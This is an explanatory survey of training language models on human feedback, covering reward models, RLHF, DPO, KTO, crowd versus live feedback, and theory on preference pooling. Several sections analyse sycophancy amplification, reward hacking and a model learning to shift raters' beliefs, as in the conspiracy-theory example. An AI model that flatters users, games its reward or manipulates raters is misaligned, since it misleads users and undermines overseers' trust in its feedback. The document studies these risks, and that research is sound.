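# Training language models on feedback from users and crowd annotators: methods, biases and trade-offs

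## How human feedback trains a language model

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text and generates text by sampling from them. Chatbots and coding assistants run on such models. Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting it until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to shape how the model responds to people, and much of it depends on human judgments about which answers are good.

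Companies get those judgments in two ways. In crowd annotation, many recruited people, usually paid, produce judgments or example answers on request. Live feedback is any sign of approval or disapproval from people using a deployed model for their own purposes, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, a complaint, or a decision to keep or delete a suggested line of code. The training mathematics is much the same for both, but they differ in who judges, what those people see and why they give feedback, and these differences can affect the finished model.

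### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model that has only been pretrained makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since web pages often list questions together. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) attributes this to the training objective, because predicting the next token on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions.

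The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Developers pair each prompt with a good answer and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of that answer. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, but the text is different. About 40 contractors supplied the examples for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. Today much of the example text comes from other models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions ideal responses by "humans or existing models". In *Rufus-Air*, an open recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on about nine million public examples without commissioning any new human annotation.

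Training a model to imitate example answers has limits. Each example shows the model one good response but not which nearby responses are worse, and somebody has to be able to write it. People can tell the better of two answers far more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert gives this as a core reason why comparisons work so well in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

### From comparisons to a reward

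To collect comparisons, developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask a person which is best. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first tried asking for absolute scores. People struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, so the researchers had labellers pick the best of four answers instead. Annotation screens often offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but developers commonly collapse the grades into a plain win or loss before training, as Lambert notes. A win means only that the labeller judged one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

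A pile of comparisons cannot score a new answer. For that, developers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgments to give any answer a score. They usually start from a copy of the fine-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

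P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give an even chance. A reward gap of 1 means that the better answer wins about 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training the reward model consists of minimising

loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

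averaged over all the comparisons. When the reward model puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss is about 0.31. When it puts the winner behind by 1, the loss is about 1.31, and the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons alone do not make scores comparable across prompts. The formula also fits one set of scores to all annotators. If 73% of annotators always prefer A and the other 27% always prefer B, the fitted difference is 1, the same as if every annotator chose A 73% of the time. A company that pools the labels therefore cannot tell disagreement between groups from uncertainty shared by all annotators.

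### Optimising the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward model, which is itself trained on human judgments. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), shifts probability towards answers that scored well.

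With nothing to hold it back, the policy can drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Writing π₀ for the starting model and π for the policy in training, they maximise

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] over answers y that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours answers that were unlikely under the starting model. The coefficient β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for this divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was valid. In their story-continuation tasks, they had asked the labellers to judge only style, so they also used the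 penalty to keep the writing coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

At its optimum, RLHF reweights the answers the model could already write. It multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. An extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds relative to another answer by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1, so a small difference in what people approve of can become a large one in what the model writes. Calculating Z(x) for real text would take far too much computation, so PPO and similar methods only approach the optimum, by trial and adjustment.

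Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical division of labour, in which automatic checks are preferred where a task has an objective test and a learned reward model is used where no clean right answer exists. Chang and colleagues trained in eight stages, putting reasoning and code straight after SFT and leaving RLHF until last. They chose this order to limit reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A judge of open-ended writing is easier to fool than a program that checks a sum, so they gave the policy the least time to exploit the judge. The RLHF stage still raised the model's win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%.

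### Training without a reward model

PPO needs a separate reward model and a steady supply of fresh samples. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs neither. They solved the optimum above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the intractable term cancels. What remains gives the chance that one answer beats another purely in terms of the policy and the starting model. Developers can then train the policy on the comparisons directly, with w for the winner and l for the loser:

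loss = −log σ(β · log[π(w|x)/π₀(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x)/π₀(l|x)])

Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. On models of up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or improved on existing methods in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

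DPO is equivalent to RLHF in theory, but only approximately so in practice. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) attributes the difference to the KL term, which is an average over answers generated by the current policy. Measuring this term requires sampling from that policy, but DPO trains on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, which has no information about answers the policy has begun to generate outside it.

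DPO still needs pairs. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) takes single answers, each with a label of good or bad, which is the form in which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down arrives. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, borrowed the idea from prospect theory, the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In KTO the quantity that gains or loses is s = log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], which measures how much likelier the policy has made the answer. The reference point z is an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted from the starting model. Training maximises the average of

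λ · σ(β(s − z)) for a good answer, and λ · σ(β(z − s)) for a bad one.

If the policy makes a good answer more likely through a broad change to everything it writes, z also rises and cancels the gain, so only a change specific to what made the answer good helps. Developers can set the weight λ differently for good and bad labels to correct for imbalanced feedback, such as ten complaints for every compliment.

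KTO matched or beat DPO on models from one to 30 billion parameters. With a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, it still did so after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the good examples. This evidence is encouraging for live feedback but indirect, because Ethayarajh and colleagues made their labels by splitting up existing preference pairs. KTO's mathematics also mean that an example whose label strongly contradicts the policy has almost no effect on training. This limits the harm from mistaken labels, but it also loses the correction when a user catches a real error about which the policy was confident.

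### One request, two channels

Suppose a tenant types into a chatbot: my landlord is keeping my deposit because of scuffed walls, is he allowed to?

In the crowd channel, the company removes personal details from the request and puts it in a queue. Some weeks later, an annotator opens it with two answers. Answer A says the landlord is in the wrong, while answer B explains that ordinary wear does not usually count as damage and asks where the tenant lives. The annotator works from written guidelines on what to do when an answer is friendly but may be inaccurate, and has perhaps a few minutes to look up the law. They mark B as slightly better, and the company stores the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

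In the live channel, the tenant sees one answer, say A. They might press the thumbs-up because it is what they hoped to read. Such a deliberate rating is explicit feedback. More probably, they press nothing and write "I'm in Leeds, does that change anything?", copy the answer into an angry email, or close the window. Whatever the company infers from such behaviour is implicit feedback, which needs interpreting because a satisfied tenant and one who gave up might both close the window. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports that users also leave finer traces, spending more time on a response they like and tending to read it to the end.

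The live record contains only one answer to each request. Showing two every time would double the reading for users who came to solve a problem. ChatGPT occasionally shows a pair, and Lambert reproduces one in which the two answers were so alike that a preference between them would carry little information. Generated images are easier to compare, because a user can judge four pictures at a glance. A company also cannot simply pair answers from successive turns, because once the tenant has mentioned Leeds, the next answer responds to a different prompt.

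Developers have found several ways to train on feedback about single answers instead of pairs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a classifier on a million chatbot answers to predict which would receive a heart from the user. They call hearts implicit feedback, although giving one is a deliberate act and so explicit in the usual sense. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative, even if the user just hadn't bothered to react. Comparing two answers to the same prompt cancels out the prompt's effect on the ratings, but this method has no such comparison. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations with the chatbot, recommendations and personal writing, so a classifier can do fairly well just by recognising the topic.

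Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, use a model to write the preferred answer in each preference pair. When a user follows up with a correction, the model rewrites the original answer to reflect it. A reward model then filters out rewrites that score below the original.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the coding tool Cursor replaces paired comparisons with a reward based on what the programmer does with each suggested edit. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds 25%.

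### How the channels compare

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a paid comparison costs about $1.30 in labour, based on the bill for an earlier crowdwork project. Lambert describes a small bulk contract as about $500,000 of data, delivered in weekly batches over six weeks, and says buyers expect to discard more of the early batches than the late ones.

The main competitor to human feedback on price is a language model that stands in for the annotator, at one to two cents per comparison. Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models on human and synthetic data at equal budgets, and human data did not win at any of the matched budgets. It never overtook the best synthetic result on summarisation, and did so on helpfulness only at $13,000, for two of the three models. However, a language model judged the results, and language models had also written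 and labelled the synthetic data, so part of the synthetic data's advantage may come from preferences the models share. In a check of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with two human raters about as often as they agreed with each other.

Live feedback costs almost nothing per signal. The company pays for the product and the logging, and users bear a burden when they receive answers from a version still under trial. The volume of feedback is another advantage, though a smaller one than raw traffic suggests. Cursor's suggestion model handles more than 400 million requests a day, but deliberate ratings are rare everywhere. About 0.1% of the messages from Meta's chatbot receive a heart. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) found that developers gave thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant inside Google, while an automated reading of the developer's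 next prompt detected satisfaction or annoyance on about 8%.

Users know the context of their prompts better than annotators do. The tenant knows what the walls looked like, while the annotator has to guess what a stranger wanted, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged as a source of error in their own labels. But the tenant may not know the law. Nam and colleagues point out that a user can be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand and content with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. The annotator has less at stake in the answer, which may be an advantage. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the replies, given the risk of sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

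Incentives distort feedback from both annotators and users. Annotators work for pay and under time pressure, which encourages shortcuts. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labellers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether a summary copied sentences from the source. The models trained on these labels learned to copy. Users do not have to rate anything and have little reason to interrupt their work to do so. When they do react, it may be for reasons a developer would not want to reinforce. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. Some users also give adversarial feedback.

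Neither crowd annotators nor the users who give feedback are representative of the public. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers. Live feedback draws on a wider population but leans towards heavy users and people inclined to click feedback buttons. It also brings in more varied requests. Jin and colleagues measured the average distance between requests in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations, and got 0.865, against 0.751 for an older annotated dataset and 0.848 for a newer one. The difference from the newer dataset is slight, and varied requests can still come from a narrow set of people.

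### Offline, iterated and on-policy training

A label describes an answer from one version of the model, and training changes the model. In offline training, developers collect all the labels beforehand. In iterated training, they repeatedly collect comparisons of the current model's answers and retrain the reward model and the policy. Data is on-policy if it comes from the version of the model being trained, and off-policy if it comes from an older version or a different model.

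In RLHF, PPO learns on-policy, from answers the current policy has just written, but the reward model that scores them may have been trained offline, on labels for a much older model's answers. As the policy changes, it produces kinds of text that no person has judged. Ziegler and colleagues tested how much this matters by training some policies with fresh labels throughout and others only with labels on the original model's answers. On summaries of Reddit posts, labellers preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time. On the simpler style tasks the two did equally well, so the benefit seems to depend on how much training has to change the model.

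According to Lambert, people who buy preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, to mean answers from the same family of models. They could hardly use a stricter definition when their data arrives weekly. Live products can, because they can collect feedback on the latest version of a model. After every update to its suggestion model, Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their reactions, a cycle that Jackson and colleagues say takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours for Composer, the company's coding agent, with automated tests before each release. These short cycles keep the labels current but leave little time for anyone to examine a new version and notice a change that the tests do not cover.

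### What each kind of study can establish

Claims about training on human feedback rest on theory, training experiments and measurements of labels. Theory works out what follows from assumptions. For example, the closed-form optimum holds if training fully maximises the stated objective, but the derivation cannot show whether a real training run does so. Training experiments provide part of that evidence. Researchers train models that differ in one respect, such as the source of the labels, and can then attribute a difference in behaviour to that factor, at least for models and data like theirs. Label measurements examine the judgments themselves, for instance how often annotators agree or whether length sways them. They can establish that labels are biased, but not that the bias survives training.

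Log studies examine conversations that would have happened without the study. They are the best source on what users do, but a weak one on why they do it. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose prompts had a more negative tone were somewhat less likely to come back (a correlation of 0.15), though poor answers may have driven them away, or hard tasks may have caused both the negative tone and the departures. An A/B test removes that doubt by randomly assigning users to different versions of a product. Han and colleagues saw 28% more hearts on the version they had trained hardest for hearts, and the training caused that increase, but the number of hearts doesn't show whether those users were better off.

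A case report describes one event, as OpenAI's did after the company withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. It can prove that a failure happens in real products and include details that no outsider could obtain. It is poor evidence about causes, since companies tend to change several things at once. Simulations replace users with programs, so the experimenter knows exactly what each "user" wants and can test harmful situations without harming anyone. Their results are only as good as the imitation, and Jackson and colleagues remark that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Trials randomly assign real people to different models and measure what those people believe, decide or feel afterwards. They provide the most direct evidence on whether a model trained for approval serves its users, but they usually have small samples, short exposure and tasks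 that the participants did not choose.

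## What theory predicts about training on approval

Because the optimum of RLHF has an exact formula, theorists can work out what training on approval should do before anyone trains a model. They have made three predictions. First, if raters slightly prefer responses that agree with them, training will give the model a strong tendency to agree. Second, pooling the judgments of people who want different things can produce a model that serves them badly, even on average. Third, a model that can change the people who rate it can earn reward by doing so. Each prediction depends on assumptions about raters and training, and can fail if those assumptions are wrong.

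### A slight preference for agreement grows

Suppose a user states something false and asks the model about it. The model has two possible answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, and before RLHF it gives each half the time. Raters pick the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons, so under Bradley-Terry its reward is higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The RLHF optimum multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β), which is the same as (0.55/0.45)^(1/β). With β = 0.1 that factor is about 7.4, so the trained model agrees about 88% of the time. With β = 1 it would agree 55% of the time, just as the raters do, and with β = 0.05 about 98%.

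A real model can write countless answers, some of which agree with the user and some of which don't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. Let p be the probability that the starting model agrees with the false claim. Let m₁ be the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ the same average over its correcting answers, and Z the average over all of them. Then

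change in the rate of agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

The numerator is the covariance, under the starting model, between agreeing and the exponential of the reward. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exponential reward than other answers. In the two-answer example, the formula gives 0.25 × 6.4/4.2, or about 0.38, which is the rise from 50% to 88%.

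Because of the factor p(1 − p), the risk is greatest when the starting model agrees with a falsehood about half the time, and fairly small when it rarely does. If it agrees only 1% of the time, the same raters and the same β raise that to about 7%.

When training changes the model only slightly (β is large), only average rewards matter, and agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 1. Correcting answers have the higher average, 0.2 compared with 0.1, and with β = 1 training makes the model more truthful. With β = 0.1, m₁ is about 300 times m₀, and the model ends up agreeing nearly always, which a developer who checks only average scores would not expect.

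The tilt in the reward comes from the labels on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the agreeing answer's average reward advantage equals its average log-odds of winning these comparisons. This average can favour correction even when agreement is more likely to win in most comparisons. For example, it favours correction if agreement wins 55% of the time against nine in ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. Label studies have found that annotators lean towards agreement, other things being equal.

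To measure how often reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions and had a model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N selection, a substitute for RLHF that takes less compute, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. As N grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. This test is weaker than it sounds because the researchers used reward scores both to sort the prompts and to select the answers, although the sorting used answers from a different language model. The results also show that the theory does not predict more agreement with users' mistakes in every case, since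 optimising the reward should make a model more truthful on most of these prompts.

The mathematics assumes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the exact optimum, so the 88% is an illustration rather than a forecast. The predicted direction of change is easier to test. The theory would be wrong, or at least irrelevant to practice, if harder optimisation made models more sycophantic on prompts where answers that correct the user score higher than answers that agree, both on average and at the top of the range. It would also be in doubt if agreement did not rise where the reward favours it and the starting model is unsure.

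Shapira and colleagues propose a correction. Among all policies that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model, they find the one closest in KL terms to the ordinary RLHF optimum. A developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false claim:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁/m₀))

In the two-answer example, λ is 0.2, which cancels the reward gap and returns the model to agreeing half the time. That rate is still high because the correction stops training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the model already had. The correction also requires a program that can detect agreement and a way to know which of the users' claims are false. A policy in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers proved that their correction changes the RLHF optimum as little as possible, but they have not yet tested whether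 it preserves the other benefits of RLHF better than cruder penalties do.

They also offer a conjecture that applies to live feedback. A rater may favour an agreeable answer out of politeness, or because the rater holds the same mistaken belief. If shared belief matters much, reward models should be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person always shares any misconception in the prompt, while a separate annotator may not.

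### Pooling people who disagree

The 55% in the example could come from raters who are each inconsistent or from two groups with fixed, opposing preferences, and a reward model cannot distinguish the two cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not available to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. The paper gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training removes the information. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students may not learn how to pay for college.

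Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on such a mixture ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer drawn from the pool. The proof relies on an identity that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. At the best fit, the reward model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate, the scores must put the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

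Under Borda count, an option that beats every other head-to-head can still lose. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival by three votes to two. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A, and B gets the highest reward. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the rule's known failures. One could defend the result, since B is nobody's last choice and A is the last choice of two raters. Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as a preference for broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones, which the rule's critics regard as a preference for blandness.

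Choices that seem technical change which answer wins. If the developer had never sampled C, A would have won. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of near-copies in the pool can affect the rewards of the other answers. Many developers also reduce several raters' labels to a majority vote before they train the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. Under that rule, A comes first.

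A more serious problem is that a vote does not record how much the voter cares. Suppose that answer A leaves 51% of users better off than answer B by 1 unit and the other 49% worse off by 10 units. Across 100 users, A does 439 units of net harm relative to B. If all users reliably pick the answer that is better for them, A wins 51% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. With β = 0.1, a model that wrote A 50% of the time before training would write it about 60% of the time afterward.

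Now suppose that users make mistakes, and that each user's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on their own stakes. Someone who gains 1 unit from A picks it 73% of the time, and someone who loses 10 almost never does. A wins only about 37% of comparisons, and the trained model hardly ever writes it. The mistakes improve the outcome because people err more often when little is at stake, so their error rate reflects how strong their preferences are.

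This works only while the stakes are fairly small. If the 51% gained 5 units instead of 1, they would pick A 99% of the time. A would then win 50.7% of comparisons, although it would still do 235 units of net harm per 100 users. The logistic curve is nearly flat at stakes this large, so users who lose 10 units reject A only slightly more consistently than users who gain 5 units choose it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that if hidden context scatters people's opinions of every answer independently and in the same way, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons still ranks answers by average benefit, apart from some unusual cases. Ordinary carelessness may well meet this condition, but the Pell Grant case does not, because opinions about one particular answer split by income. They proved that without some such condition, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit,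 however many comparisons it receives. They also warn that a system that followed whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much benefit a method can lose in this way. They define a method's distortion as the average benefit of the best possible policy divided by the average benefit of the policy the method produces, in the worst case. They scale each user's benefit from 0 to 1 and assume that a user prefers one answer to another with probability σ(c × difference in benefit). The number c measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

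(c/2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 1.08 for c = 1, 2.5 for c = 5 and 5 for c = 10. As choices become perfectly reliable, the possible loss grows without limit.

The proof constructs a population in which a small minority benefits greatly from one special answer and not at all from the others. Everyone else benefits slightly from every answer except that one. With the right group sizes, every answer beats every other exactly half the time, so the data don't show which answer is special and a method can only guess.

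RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about c when c is large, roughly double the unavoidable amount. With the constraint, its distortion can grow exponentially in c. This happens when most comparisons involve an answer that the policy can hardly use, because the reward model fits those comparisons well but inaccurately scores the answers the policy has to choose between. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF would avoid this exponential growth if the compared answers came from the starting model.

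Nash learning from human feedback, which does not use a single score, reaches the limit exactly. It looks for a policy whose answers, on average, win at least half of their comparisons with any other policy's answers. Because the policy randomises, the method also handles cycles, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. No set of scores can represent a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. However, the proof concerns preferences in general, and annotators who share most of their tastes may produce far fewer cycles.

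A good average can still hide a neglected minority. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, compared what a group gets from a model trained on one pooled reward with what it would get from a model trained on its own. They proved that the shortfall is at least

K · ε(1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences stand apart from everyone else's, and K depends on the reward model. The bound is largest for small, distinctive groups and for weak KL penalties. In a demonstration with film reviews, most of the simulated feedback rewarded positive sentiment and a minority rewarded brevity. The trained model wrote very positive reviews and ignored brevity altogether. Chakraborty and colleagues call their theorem an impossibility result, which sounds stronger than it is. It rules out giving every group its ideal model, and no shared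 model could do that if the groups' ideals conflict.

These results are theorems, so experiments can only show whether they apply in practice. The voting results assume a reward model that can give each answer any score, whereas a real one has to generalise from features that answers share. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proof that a reward linear in such features can misrank two answers even when every annotator agrees on which is better. To test whether pooling does harm in a particular product, a company could measure how much its users benefit from different answers, using some method other than comparisons. If the pooled reward ranked the answers in the same order as average benefit, both overall and within each sizeable group, the concern about pooling would not apply to that product.

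### Changing the person who rates

The analysis so far assumes that raters' preferences don't change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They add a variable for the person's state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions, to the standard model of sequential decisions, and let the AI's actions change it. The same action can then earn different rewards depending on the state of mind from which the person judges it.

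Their main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one anyway, he rates it −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one +100. If inaction scores zero, showing him conspiracy theories breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him against his original wishes, although he will approve afterwards.

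Carroll and colleagues generalise this to any setting with two states of mind and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, then influence is optimal over a long enough period, because the extra reward eventually exceeds whatever reward was lost in changing them.

An obvious response is to make the system short-sighted so that it never collects the later gains, which removes some incentives but creates others. A recommender that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though the attention it gains is followed by a loss of trust. A longer horizon would take that loss into account, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

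In ordinary RLHF, a model can influence annotators even over the short horizon of a single answer, because they rate the answer after reading it. By then, any flattery, air of authority or concealed weakness has already had its effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken RLHF to an objective in which the person judges everything that came before from their final state of mind. A model in a live product has more room to influence users if it is rewarded for what they do over weeks, such as returning or subscribing.

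If a person's preferences can change, someone has to decide which of those preferences the model should satisfy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding and find a flaw in each.

| Whose judgment the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
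| The person at the start | Early views become locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on that path, and may still gain by influencing them |
| The person at each moment, with a ban on altering how they develop | Doing nothing is often the only thing allowed |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Delayed harms such as lost trust don't count |
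| One state of mind that the developer considers correct | The developer has to choose it, and the AI may still push the person away from it |
| Every state of mind the person could reach, all of which must find the result at least as good as inaction | Doing nothing may again be the only thing allowed |

Trusting the person's starting preferences can backfire, even though it seems the safest choice. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after he comes to dislike it.

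Influence can also be good. People use tutors and therapy chatbots because they want to change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that developers should measure and govern how AI systems shape preferences, not just match the preferences people already have. That seems right, but it leaves open who decides which changes are good.

The prediction holds only if the model can shift people's judgment, happens to find ways to do so during training, and gets enough extra reward from the people it shifts to outweigh any reward it loses in the process. One could test it by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with raters whom its answers can sway and one with raters whose standards are fixed in advance. If the first copy learned no more persuasion or concealment than the second, the incentive would not matter in that setting. Researchers have looked for this kind of learned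 manipulation in experiments with simulated users.

### Better labels, separate rewards and constraints

The most direct response to the pooling problem is to collect labels that record more than which answer won. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, across more than 25,000 pairs. They were concerned more with priorities between prompts than with disagreement between people. An answer that corrects a dangerous medical error and one that corrects a spelling mistake both win nearly every comparison, so Bradley-Terry treats the two corrections as equally important. They proved that no algorithm can always find the best model from wins and losses alone.

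Labellers reported that the price labels took only about 6–10% longer to give. A model trained on them predicted new price labels with 56% less error than one trained on wins and losses. This is expected, since only the first was trained on prices, but the models trained on prices also did better on outside benchmarks such as Arena-Hard. However, the prices were hypothetical, and the researchers divided each labeller's figures by that labeller's own spread, which makes labellers comparable but erases any difference in how much they care overall.

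Halpern and colleagues describe less demanding ways to recover strength of preference. Under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to work out the mix of types in a population, but one is not. The time a person takes to choose also helps indicate how strong the preference is. A company with live feedback could in principle link several ratings from the same user, but not if it pools them anonymously. Better labels would reduce amplification only if they also removed the lean towards agreement, for example by having someone other than the user judge the answer. Even then, better labels would not address influence, since a person whose mind the model has changed can report the new preference sincerely and in detail.

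Other researchers keep rewards separate and drop the assumption that one score or one policy can serve everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues learn a reward model for each group and train the policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. This requires a common scale for the groups' rewards. Preference comparisons do not provide one, just as they do not make scores comparable across prompts, so which group looks worst off can be arbitrary.

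Siththaranjan and colleagues instead have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer. The range is wider where hidden context makes raters disagree. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which criterion each rater had used. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. Scoring each answer by the bottom of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They tested only reward models, not whether a chatbot trained this way would be safer.

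*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) helps identify when separation is worthwhile. Ordinary RLHF improves welfare if the objective is settled and the reward matches it. But if the right balance between objectives is uncertain or varies, training on one fixed balance discards answers that another balance would favour.

The policy can also differ between users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, devised an algorithm that uses known facts about each user to choose between answers. It achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy for everyone. The gain depends on how well group membership predicts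 taste, and the old limit still applies where it predicts nothing. Personal reward models extend the idea to individuals. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours them but warns that a system with such detailed knowledge of its users could gradually steer what they want.

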